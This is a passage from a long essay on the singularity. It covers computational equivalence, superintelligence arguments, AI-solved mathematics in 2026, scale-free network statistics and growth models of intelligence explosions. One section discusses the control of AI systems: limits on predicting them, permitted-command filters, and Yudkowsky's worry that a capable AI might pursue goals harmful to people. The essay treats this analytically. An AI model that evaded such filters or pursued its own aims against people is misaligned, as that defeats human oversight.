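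## Philosophical argument: does computational equivalence count against superintelligence?

If Wolfram's principle is true, human thought and the patterns of Rule 110 are equally sophisticated computations, and it is hard to see in what sense a superintelligence could surpass human thought. Wolfram has used the principle to argue against the idea of superintelligence. The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about explanation.

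### Wolfram's argument in steps

In 2016 a Reddit user asked Wolfram for his thoughts on the singularity. Wolfram (2016), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, replied that intelligence "exists in lots of things, with a great deal of equivalence", which makes superintelligence "less plausible". He left out the steps, but his other writings supply most of them:

1. Thinking is a physical process that a computer could emulate.
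2. No process, natural or artificial, carries out a more sophisticated computation than a universal computer can.
3. Almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches that level, and human thinking is not obviously simple.
4. So no machine can think in a more sophisticated way than people do.
5. A superintelligence would have to think in a more sophisticated way than people do.
6. So superintelligence is implausible.

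Step 4 follows from the first three. Step 5 is a separate assumption, and without it the argument does not reach superintelligence at all.

In a note on the human future in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram expects engineers to fit the thinking of billions of people into a small piece of material, where each thought would be a pattern of changes among atoms. Electrons in an ordinary rock also move in complicated ways, and he writes that the rock may "in a fundamental sense be doing no less". He applied the same reasoning to the weather in an interview with Voices in AI. He concludes in the note that history, more than computation, defines the human condition.

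The rock example shows a problem with step 5. If equal sophistication ruled out a large gap in intelligence, people could not be much more intelligent than rocks. They plainly are, so the gap must come from something other than sophistication in Wolfram's sense, and a gap between machines and people could come from the same source. A defender might answer that people differ from rocks only in having purposes and a history, but that would still allow for a machine that pursued its purposes far more effectively than people pursue theirs.

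Wolfram seems to accept that computers can outdo him. In November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a four-hour conversation between him and Yudkowsky. According to the New Savanna blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram said he had long been used to facing computers smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter too. This fits the 2016 answer if he means that being outclassed is nothing new, but it would not reassure anyone who worries about what a smarter machine might do.

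### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. If a machine thought faster or remembered more, he says, people could make up the difference with computers or by extending their own brains. He rejects the idea that a machine might grasp explanations no person could ever follow, however much time and help they had. This would make part of the world inexplicable to us, and he considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

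This argument avoids the absurd comparison that is a problem for Wolfram's, because rocks and thunderstorms explain nothing. But no theorem supports it. Turing defined computation exactly, so mathematicians can prove that a particular machine is universal. Explanation has no agreed exact definition, and nobody has proved that people can explain everything that can be explained. Wolfram offers some informal support in his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, where he says that, in his experience, most higher abstractions do not feel "structurally different" once he has understood them.

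Deutsch also concedes a lot in his answer to the first possibility. Vinge listed very close links between people and computers as one route to the singularity. If people could keep up with a superintelligence only by extending their brains a millionfold, they would become superintelligent themselves.

### Time, memory and method

The main reply to both arguments is that Wolfram's ceiling does not account for time or memory, whereas intelligence concerns what a system achieves with limited amounts of each. A task of 10²⁰ steps takes about 317 years on a machine that carries out 10¹⁰ steps a second, but 100 seconds on one that carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second. The two machines are equivalent by Wolfram's standard, although only the second is useful to somebody who needs the answer today.

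A better method can matter more than speed. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 10²⁰. Adding them one at a time takes the slow machine those 317 years. If it uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, it needs one addition, one multiplication and one division, and finishes long before a fast machine that doesn't use the formula.

So step 5 is false. A superintelligence could consist entirely of computations that a person with enough time and paper could also carry out.

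But the sceptics are right that speed does not help equally with every problem. Suppose the only way to open a lock is to try every setting of its switches, so that each extra switch doubles the work. In 100 seconds, the slow machine can try every setting of 39 switches. The fast one, which is a hundred million times faster, can try every setting of 66, only 27 more. A cleverer machine has no advantage on a problem like this, because there is no shortcut for it to find.

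As a human example, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) recalls in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that some of his fellow undergraduates could understand new mathematical ideas, but much more slowly than the best students. Almost all of them gave up on research. They could understand the ideas, as Deutsch would insist, but they still could not compete. Sahai expects AI to give every mathematician the same experience.

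By 2025 Wolfram had largely accepted the distinction. If the subject were "computation in general", Wolfram writes, there would be little to say about bigger brains, because the principle already puts very simple systems at the highest level of computational sophistication. But brains do something narrower. They reduce a great deal of sensory data to a few decisions, usually without simulating the world in detail. They can do this because a computationally irreducible system always contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let an observer predict some of its behaviour without following every step. A bigger brain could hold more of these pockets in mind.

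Wolfram gives some examples of how a larger mind might differ from ours. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while a neural network may contain millions of internal concepts, most of which have no name. Adults can keep five to seven items in working memory, and a larger brain could keep more and so follow more deeply nested phrases. People learned to fly helicopters but couldn't fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the task, because there were too many things to control at once. He compares a person listening to a much larger mind with a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognises only "sit" or "fetch".

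He still thinks no brain, however large, could overcome full irreducibility. But he also writes that people like to imagine their minds are at the top of what is possible, and that this is pretty clearly untrue. He therefore keeps the principle, but in this essay it is a much weaker argument against superintelligence.

### Where a ceiling might be

Ray Kurzweil doubts that we can learn much about intelligence from the low threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he objected that a complex automaton does not evolve higher order by itself. Rule 110 can run for trillions of steps and keep making the same sort of pattern, without producing an insect, a person or a Chopin prelude. Evolution or design has to add the higher levels of organisation.

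Wolfram's defenders can answer that Rule 110 is universal, so some starting row would simulate an entire evolving world, including its insects. That is true, but the row would have to contain that world's laws and starting conditions. Kurzweil's objection therefore still holds as a point about software. A universal machine can run any program, and its intelligence depends on which one it runs. For example, a laptop that prints zeros for ever has the same computational power as one that proves theorems, but it runs a different program.

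Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether intelligence itself has an upper limit. He used a measure that he had developed with Shane Legg, in which an agent acts in an environment and collects a total reward between 0 and 1. Its intelligence is

ϒ = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, *V*(μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Success in simple environments therefore counts most. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because no computer can calculate its choices.

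On this definition, intelligence has a ceiling, but the formula does not show how close people are to it, which varies from task to task. A child who has learned never to lose at noughts and crosses plays as well as any superintelligence could. Professional Go players, despite centuries of accumulated skill, turned out to be well below the ceiling when computers overtook them.

Hutter also separates greater intelligence from speed. If simulated people and their world run a thousand times faster, only somebody outside the simulation notices the change. A fast AI has an advantage only over something slower, such as a human rival, and its speed helps much less when it has to wait for a crop to grow.

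Chalmers made the best-known philosophical case for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He accepted that physics or computation may limit intelligence but saw no reason to think the limit lies near the human level. He asked whether machines could exceed the best human by as much as the best human exceeds a mouse. Wolfram's principle gives no grounds for denying this, because it does not distinguish between human and mouse intelligence either.

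Diminishing returns seem a more serious obstacle. Chalmers's argument depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first generation of machines improves on people by 10 per cent, the next improves on the first by 5 per cent, and the gain keeps halving. No later generation would be more than about 21 per cent better than people. Progress would then stop far below any limit set by physics, for reasons unrelated to computational equivalence.

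### The mathematics of 2026

This debate had little evidence until 2026, when AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics in large numbers. Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers this unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all, working with the company's internal Claude models.

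Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes Binder's figures for the top 300 mathematical problems. Of the 95 resolved during 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88, and people without AI resolved seven. By the blog's estimate, the last six months brought as much progress as 25 years of ordinary research.

The solutions were also cheap. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. On average, each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Together they took about 1,100 hours, or half a working year for one mathematician, not counting failed attempts.

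None of this contradicts Wolfram's claim about the limits of computation, because the AI systems did not compute anything formerly uncomputable. A very simple program could in principle have found every one of these proofs by writing out all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each was a valid proof. But a proof only 1,000 binary digits long would come after about 10³⁰¹ shorter strings, so nobody will ever find one that way. The AI systems took hours to find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find in decades.

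The record does count against the 2016 answer if "less plausible" was a forecast that machines would not far outperform the best people, because they now do so in solving well-defined mathematical problems. A more recent judgement is also out of date. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram compares language models to a new kind of wild animal that people discovered in 2022. He saw "not a lot of evidence" for others' predictions that the animal would become much stronger and smarter, but there was plenty less than a year later.

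Deutsch's claim is harder to test. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, under standard assumptions, there are many optimisation problems for which no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the approximations known methods give. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, called part of the construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. With that help, she was recovering some of its key claims on the first evening. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who come to understand the new ideas will find uses for them. So far this looks like a large difference in speed, which Deutsch allows, and there is no sign of a proof that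 people could never follow.

Other proofs used recognisably human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". This resembles Wolfram's 2025 suggestion that bigger brains or AIs would draw "grand analogies" between fields that no single person knows well enough.

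The count may be a poor guide to how fast ability is growing. If many famous problems lay just beyond the best mathematicians, a steady rise in ability could have let AI solve many of them within months, much as steady growth looks like a leap in Sandberg's linear takeover. The count could also fall while ability is still rising. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that people are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent more problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything.

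Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof. A superintelligence would have to outdo people even in work where nobody can tell for years whether an answer was right.

### Universality as an argument for a sudden jump

Computational equivalence can also support the case for superintelligence. If almost nothing lies between simple systems and universal ones, a small improvement might make a simple machine universal. Deutsch calls this "the jump to universality" and describes many cases of it. For example, Roman numerals require new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number.

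Counter machines are a clear example of a true discontinuity in computing power. A counter machine stores whole numbers in counters. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and check whether a counter holds zero. A machine with one counter is not universal, but Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two counters is, and there is no machine in between.

The second counter greatly expands the set of things the machine can compute, but in practice it brings almost no benefit. Minsky's machine stores several numbers in one by using them as exponents of primes, so that 10 and 20 become 2¹⁰ × 3²⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. To add 1 to the first number, the machine has to double this product, which it can do only by counting. That takes more than ten trillion steps, or about 18 minutes at 10¹⁰ steps a second.

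Long delays can also follow a jump to universality. Charles Babbage designed a universal computer in the 1830s, but nobody built a working one until the 1940s. The delay was much longer in Deutsch's example of the genetic code. The code took its present form when all life was single-celled, and it could already specify a whale, but whales appeared more than three billion years later.

The simplest reply to the threshold argument is that computers crossed this threshold about eighty years ago, so crossing it cannot be a future event that sets off the singularity. Anyone who argues that the change will be sudden needs a different threshold, and Deutsch offers one. He thinks a program either is a universal explainer or is not, so the first universal explainer might appear through a single breakthrough after years of programs that could not explain anything.

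On Deutsch's theory, however, this jump would end at the human level, because no higher kind of explainer exists. Whether the new program then surpassed people would depend on its speed and memory. People would have some time to adjust if the program needed the world's largest data centre to think as fast as one person, but the change would be abrupt in practice if it ran a million times faster than a person on the first day. The philosophical argument can't be used to predict which would happen, because that depends on how much computing the program needs.

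### Does irreducibility hide the future?

Writers who call the singularity a prediction horizon can appeal to computational irreducibility. If a civilisation of superintelligent machines is an irreducible process, nobody can work out its future faster than it unfolds.

But the same reasoning applies to the present. By Wolfram's principle, the weather and today's economy are as sophisticated as any future civilisation, so irreducibility does not get worse when machines overtake people and cannot mark a horizon at that date or any other. Vinge's version also requires that the features people can now forecast will stop being forecastable once greater minds are in charge. That claim about minds may well be true, but computational equivalence does not support it.

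Irreducibility is a more pressing concern when applied to individual AI systems. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, Wolfram observes that engineers have traditionally built things simple enough to predict. Searching the space of all possible programs finds much less predictable ones, and he places modern machine learning somewhere between traditional engineering and such a search. If a trained system is irreducible, inspecting it may not reveal what it will do, and someone would have to run it to find out.

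Engineers can often test a copy of an AI before they give the original any power. But the original will meet situations the copy did not, so it may behave differently even if the software is identical. No general method can make up for this, because the halting problem rules out a program that could determine, for every possible AI, whether it will *ever* take some forbidden action.

This impossibility applies to all programs taken together, but engineers need an answer for only one, which they can design to make that answer easier to find. Suppose an AI of any complexity can act on the world only through a filter that passes ten permitted commands and blocks everything else. As long as the filter works, its designers know that no other command will get through, even though they cannot predict the order in which the AI will send the permitted ones. They still have to work out what harm the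 ten permitted commands could do.

People can also predict outcomes without predicting the steps towards them. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game against Garry Kasparov, a former world champion. An amateur cannot foresee Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But the amateur can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a coarse-grained summary of an automaton can be predictable even when the details are not. Yudkowsky's fears about AI rest on a forecast of this kind, that a sufficiently capable system will get what it aims for.

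This caused friction in the 2024 conversation. In the forum thread *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, one listener complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility although Yudkowsky's argument might not depend on it. Another recounted Wolfram's suggestion that a mind thinking a million times faster than ours might have an alien but equally valid physics. This listener answered that people can keep their own description of the world and ask whether, in that description, the machine kills them.

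This reply works only if the outcome is easier to predict than the steps. In chess it is, because the rules define winning and Kasparov has a long record of doing it. For a new AI system, people may not know what it is aiming for, and there is no record of contests between people and machines far more capable than them in every field. Forecasts of disaster and of safety both need evidence that the outcome can be predicted without following every step.

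Sceptics can argue that irreducibility limits a superintelligence too. To steer events decades ahead, it would have to monitor and correct its plans, because it would face the same irreducible world as everyone else. It would still have an advantage if it corrected them faster than its opponents or knew more of the world's regularities than they did.

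## Statistical surveys: how many real networks are scale-free

The mathematical results about hubs, including the finding that spreading has no threshold, assume a network whose degrees follow a power law with gamma of 3 or less. Whether real networks meet this condition is an empirical question that counting their links can help answer. Estimates of the share of real networks that are scale-free run from 4 per cent to about half, and much of the difference comes from what each research team counts as a power law.

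### Why a straight line is weak evidence

In a power law, plotting the logarithm of the share of nodes with degree *k* against the logarithm of *k* gives a straight line with a slope of minus gamma. Many early studies of networks relied on such plots. If the points looked straight enough, the researchers concluded that the network followed a power law and estimated gamma from the slope.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how easily a straight-looking plot can mislead. They drew 100 numbers from a power law, 100 from an exponential distribution and 100 from a log-normal, a distribution in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three plots looked roughly straight. A log-normal plot bends, but slowly. In their example the slope steepens from about −1.6 at 15, the smallest value they kept, to about −2.2 at 150, and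 only about eight of the 100 numbers should be larger than 150.

The slope can also be badly wrong when the data do follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power-law distribution with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to the plotted frequencies gave an exponent of 1.5, and the margin of error did not reveal the problem.

### How a proper test works

Few real distributions follow a power law down to their smallest values, so the researcher first chooses a lower cutoff. For each possible cutoff, a program fits a power law to the values above it and finds the largest gap between the actual and fitted shares of values above any given size. The researcher keeps the cutoff for which this gap is smallest.

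The exponent comes from a formula instead of a line. If *n* nodes have degrees *k*ᵢ at or above the cutoff *k*ₘᵢₙ, the estimate is

gamma = 1 + *n* / Σ ln(*k*ᵢ/*k*ₘᵢₙ).

This version is for continuous quantities. For whole numbers such as degrees, subtracting ½ from *k*ₘᵢₙ makes it much more accurate.

The formula returns an exponent for any data, so the fit must be tested separately. The program generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, repeats the whole procedure on each, and counts how many have a larger gap than the real data. If fewer than one in ten do, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law.

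Small samples can pass the test even when they don't come from a power law, as samples of 100 drawn from log-normal and exponential distributions typically did. The last step therefore compares the power law with alternative distributions. It calculates how probable the data would be under each and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Often it isn't, and the comparison is inconclusive.

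### Broido and Clauset's survey

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied this test to 928 network data sets from an online index of research data (their preprint had 927). The networks ranged from hundreds to millions of nodes and included metabolic networks, Facebook friendships, company boards, digital circuits and fungi.

One data set can contain several degree distributions. A citation network, for example, has one for citations made, another for citations received and a third for the two together. Broido and Clauset split each data set into simple graphs with one degree distribution each, and discarded those with too few or too many links to be plausibly scale-free, which left 3,662 graphs. They then graded each data set by how many of its graphs passed their tests for scale-free structure.

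| Grade | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | In at least half the graphs, no rival fits better than the power law | 46% |
| Weakest | In at least half the graphs, the test does not reject the power law | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes above the cutoff | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with gamma between 2 and 3 in at least half the graphs | 10% |
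| Strongest | At least 90% of graphs meet the Strong requirements and at least 95% the Super-Weak one | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the grades overlap. The Super-Weak grade is only indirect evidence of scale-free structure, since a power law can fit the data better than the alternatives and still fit badly.

The log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48 per cent of data sets and significantly worse in 12 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Even the exponential, which has no heavy tail, fitted better than the power law in 41 per cent and worse in 33 per cent. These comparisons slightly favour the power law, because the alternatives have to fit the part of the data that suits the power law best.

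Results varied a lot between fields.

| Type of network | Not Scale Free | Super-Weak | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 63% | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| Social | 50% | 41% | 48% | 0% |
| Technological | 8% | 90% | 42% | 1% |

No social network reached even the Strong grade, whereas 28 per cent of technological ones did. The biological networks in the Strongest grade were mainly metabolic. All three airport networks and 46 of the 49 road networks were Not Scale Free.

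Networks of fungal and slime-mould growth account for much of the 49 per cent of data sets classed as Not Scale Free. They made up 28 per cent of the collection, and all of them fell into that category, which is unsurprising for threads that spread across a surface. Without them, only about 29 per cent of data sets would be Not Scale Free, while the Strongest share would rise only from 4 to 5 per cent.

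That top grade is demanding because nearly every graph from a data set has to qualify. When Broido and Clauset counted a data set if any one of its graphs qualified, the share rose to 18 per cent. The lower grades are also sensitive to the analysis. Broido and Clauset classed 19 per cent of social networks as Not Scale Free in their 2018 preprint and 50 per cent in the published version. They found no strongly scale-free social network in either version, so that finding is more robust than the share classed as Not Scale Free.

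*Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) calls the test's method of choosing the cutoff ad hoc, and reports that the test rejected simulated data with power-law tails. If that happens often, surveys that use the test will undercount scale-free networks.

### The case for a broader definition

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* that Broido and Clauset had looked for pure power laws, which hardly exist in real networks because these grow through many noisy processes. They compared demanding a pure power law to demanding that Newton's laws give perfect results on Earth despite friction.

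Even the Barabási–Albert model does not produce a pure power law. Its exact degree distribution is proportional to 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)), where *k* is the number of links. In a pure power law with gamma 3, nodes become eight times rarer each time the degree doubles. In the model, nodes with two links are only four times rarer than nodes with one, while nodes with 200 links are 7.9 times rarer than nodes with 100. Excluding nodes below a minimum degree removes much of this deviation, but Voitalov and colleagues found that Clauset's method still estimated the model's exponent less accurately than their own.

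They propose calling a distribution a power law if it is "regularly varying", meaning that the share of nodes with more than *k* links equals *k* to the power −(gamma − 1) multiplied by a slowly varying function ℓ(*k*). A function varies slowly if, for any fixed number *t*, the ratio ℓ(*tk*)/ℓ(*k*) approaches 1 as *k* grows. The logarithm is one example, since doubling *k* raises it by 10 per cent when *k* is 1,000 but by only 5 per cent when *k* is a million. The definition constrains only the far end of the tail, so the rest of the distribution can take any shape.

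To estimate gamma, they used three formulas from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Each formula estimates a number ξ (xi), which is 1/(gamma − 1) for a power-law tail, zero for a log-normal or an exponential, and negative for many distributions with a highest possible value. They counted a network's degrees as a power law if all three estimates were above 1/4, which corresponds to a gamma below 5. If all three were above 1/2, the corresponding gamma is below 3, and the variance of the degrees would be infinite in an infinite network.

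They applied the formulas to 115 networks of at least 1,000 nodes. Directed networks have separate distributions for incoming and outgoing links, and bipartite networks have one for each of their two kinds of node, such as users and the groups they join.

| Networks | Power law | Gamma below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 undirected | 49% | 29% |
| 49 directed, both distributions | 24% | 6% |
| 49 directed, at least one | 82% | 45% |
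| 31 bipartite, both distributions | 35% | 13% |
| 31 bipartite, at least one | 74% | 55% |

Voitalov and colleagues concluded that scale-free networks are definitely not rare, but their results differ less from Broido and Clauset's than their conclusions do. They classed 49 per cent of their networks as scale-free when allowing gamma up to 5, and 29 per cent had gamma below 3. That 29 per cent compares with the 10 per cent that Broido and Clauset placed in their Strong grade, or 13 per cent without the fungal networks. The two studies also used different collections of networks, and Voitalov and colleagues accept that the results are not directly comparable.

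They acknowledge that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute the broader definition. Their example is a growing network in which new nodes choose existing ones in proportion to degree to the power 1.15, a slightly stronger preference for well-connected nodes than in the Barabási–Albert model. In the limit of infinite size, its degrees do not follow a power law. Yet with an average of four links per node, they appear to follow one perfectly until the network has about 10¹⁷ nodes, more than ten million for every person on Earth. A definition that concerns only the limit suits theorems about infinite networks but is much less useful for predicting what an existing network will do.

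### Ideal networks and measured ones

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (Serafino, Cimini and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks deviate from a power law only because they are finite. If so, the power law should break down at a lower degree in smaller samples, and by a predictable amount. The researchers took random samples containing a quarter, a half and three-quarters of a network's nodes, and checked whether one rescaling made all the degree distributions coincide. The method correctly classified 1,000 simulated Barabási–Albert networks as scale-free and 1,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs as not scale-free.

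Many of the roughly 200 real networks from the two earlier surveys passed the test, including protein-interaction, computer and hyperlink networks. Infrastructure, transport and social networks often deviated markedly from the scale-free pattern, much as Broido and Clauset had found. But a random sample of today's network is not the same as the network at an earlier stage, so passing the test does not show that the pattern will persist as the network grows.

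Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traced the disagreement to two meanings of "scale-free". A network is scale-free in the statistical sense if its degree distribution looks like a power law now, and in the emergent sense if the distribution would approach a power law if the network kept growing in the same way for ever. A network can therefore meet one definition but not the other. Testing the emergent sense requires working out how the network grows, which is strictly impossible if nobody recorded its growth. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, similarly attributes the long disputes over statistical laws in general mainly to differences in method and interpretation, and less to new findings.

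Holme thought that by 2018 most colleagues already followed Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter's principle that whether the tail is heavy matters much more than whether it fits a power law exactly.

### Ties and the line at gamma 3

The estimate of gamma can be fragile. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) examined what happens when several nodes have exactly the cutoff degree. A common version of the fitting procedure ranks the nodes by degree and keeps the top ones, so it can keep some of these tied nodes and drop others.

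Suppose 100 nodes have more than 20 links each, and that dividing each degree by 20, taking the logarithm and adding the results gives 52. The formula for continuous quantities then gives gamma = 1 + 100/52, or 2.92. If 12 nodes with exactly 20 links are also included, each adds one to the count but nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 20/20 is zero. Gamma becomes 1 + 112/52, or 3.15. The estimate has risen above 3, the threshold between infinite and finite variance in the limit, although the data and the cutoff degree are the same.

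In November 2026 Wang reported that this can happen in 9.9 per cent of 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. The share is 8.2 per cent if every graph counts equally, and a correction for ties reduces the 9.9 per cent to 5.1 per cent. Wang's exponent equals gamma minus one, so Wang's boundary of 2 corresponds to a gamma of 3.

Broido and Clauset's fits keep or drop tied nodes as a group, so this fault does not affect their results. But switching between their method and the one Wang studied moves 10.6 per cent of the sequences across the boundary, partly because theirs typically keeps several times as many nodes. Even in one set of simulated networks with a million nodes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true exponent only 58 per cent of the time. A single estimate of 2.9 is therefore poor evidence that a network is on the infinite-variance side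 of the boundary.

### How a cutoff restores the threshold

An epidemic threshold of zero requires hubs that grow without limit, and every real network is finite. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, calculated what a maximum degree does. The threshold is the mean degree divided by the mean squared degree. Take gamma 2.5, a minimum degree of 1 and a maximum of *K*, and treat degree as a continuous quantity. Leaving out a factor common to both, the mean degree is

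∫ *k* × *k*^(−2.5) d*k* = 2(1 − 1/√*K*),

and the mean squared degree is

∫ *k*² × *k*^(−2.5) d*k* = 2(√*K* − 1),

with both integrals running from 1 to *K*. Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold of exactly 1/√*K*.

If no node can have more than 100 links, the threshold is 0.1, and if the limit is 10,000, it is 0.01. (Summing over whole numbers instead raises both thresholds by about 30 per cent.) *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) mentions such limits, including the number of people who fit into a place and the time each person has for meeting others. These limits need not rise as the population grows. If the limit stays at 100 links, the threshold is 0.1 whether the network has a million nodes or a billion.

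The restored threshold is still low compared with the threshold of about 0.33 in a network where every node has about three links, roughly the average here. But crossing it has little effect at first. With a limit of 10,000 links and a spreading rate 10 per cent above the threshold, only about one node in 10,000 is infected at any time. In the network without hubs, a rate 10 per cent above its own threshold keeps 9 per cent of nodes infected.

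A similar calculation supports Stumpf and Porter's principle by showing that a heavy tail, whatever its exact form, is enough to let weakly contagious infections spread. The log-normal distribution that Clauset and colleagues used in their demonstration has a finite variance, so in an infinite network with those degrees, the threshold for an infection that leaves nodes immune is above zero. But it is only about 0.002, compared with 0.1 in an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same mean degree.

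The epidemic threshold can fall towards zero even when the variance in the number of links per node is finite. According to *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), this happens as the network grows if nodes can catch the infection repeatedly and the largest hub keeps growing too. It holds even for gamma above 3, because a big enough hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another. If recovery brings immunity, the threshold stays above zero for gamma above 3.

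Broido and Clauset also looked for infinite variance without fitting a curve. If most networks had gamma between 2 and 3, the ratio of the mean squared degree to the square of the mean degree should rise steeply with network size. Across their 3,662 graphs they found no such general pattern, and networks of 100 to 1,000 nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. This test is indirect because it compares different networks rather than one network as it grows, but it avoids the disputes over cutoffs and ties.

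Supporters of a sudden singularity therefore cannot assume that every large network is scale-free and will spread any innovation, however weak. The rarity of pure power laws gives sceptics little help either, because networks with log-normal degrees also have low thresholds. Unlike the ideal scale-free network, they have a definite tipping point at which a giant component first appears, though its size does not jump. For a forecast about a particular network, its measured mean squared degree and the limits on its largest hubs are more useful than knowing whether it is scale-free.

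## Historical records: growth curves, singularity dates and jumps in technology

The singularity is a claim about change over time, whereas a count of links describes a network at one moment. Some writers have fitted growth curves to historical records and extended them to the date at which they become infinite. Others have searched the records for sudden jumps in technology to see how common they are.

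### The growth equation

Most of the fitted curves are solutions of one equation,

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ,

where *X* is a quantity such as population or knowledge, *g* sets the pace, and φ (phi) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Doubling *X* doubles its rate of growth if φ is 1 and quadruples it if φ is 2. For any φ other than 1, dividing by *X*^φ and integrating from a starting value *X*₀ gives

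*X*^(1−φ) = *X*₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)*gt*.

If φ lies between 0 and 1, *X* grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth. At φ = 1 the solution is the exponential *X*₀e^(*gt*). If φ is above 1, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

*t*\* = 1/((φ − 1)*gX*₀^(φ−1)),

when *X* becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. With φ = 2, *X*₀ = 1 and *g* = 0.02 a year, it comes after 50 years.

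| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The date depends heavily on φ. With the same *X*₀ and *g*, it is 500 years away if φ is 1.1 and 5,000 years away if φ is 1.01. Before that date the curve has no jump, since *X* passes through every value on the way up.

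Sandberg describes a paper by two economists who accept only φ = 1. They reject higher values because infinite knowledge is impossible, and lower values because these imply that knowledge started from nothing at a definite date. Sandberg replies that a curve can describe the present well even if it later goes to infinity.

### When a feedback loop reaches infinity

For AI, the value of φ depends on how research responds to more researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reviews models in which technology *A* grows at a rate proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive if ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do the research, *L* is the available computing power multiplied by the systems' efficiency. If *A*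 stands for that efficiency and computing power stays fixed, φ equals 1 + λ − β, so the model has a singularity only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7, for example, φ is 1.2 if β is 0.5, but 0.8 if β is 0.9. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, which may not be an explosion of intelligence.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, starting from 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time and 10²⁰ after just under three, but it is finite at every date. For a general growth rate *f*(*A*), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting value to infinity, so a singularity occurs only if that integral is finite.

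These equations assume that improvements feed back instantly, whereas a new AI model can take months to design and train. Ord therefore counts separate rounds of feedback and calls the time each one takes the generation time. If each generation adds the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. When every generation takes a year, the level never becomes infinite, although it does so after one year in the continuous version of the same rule.

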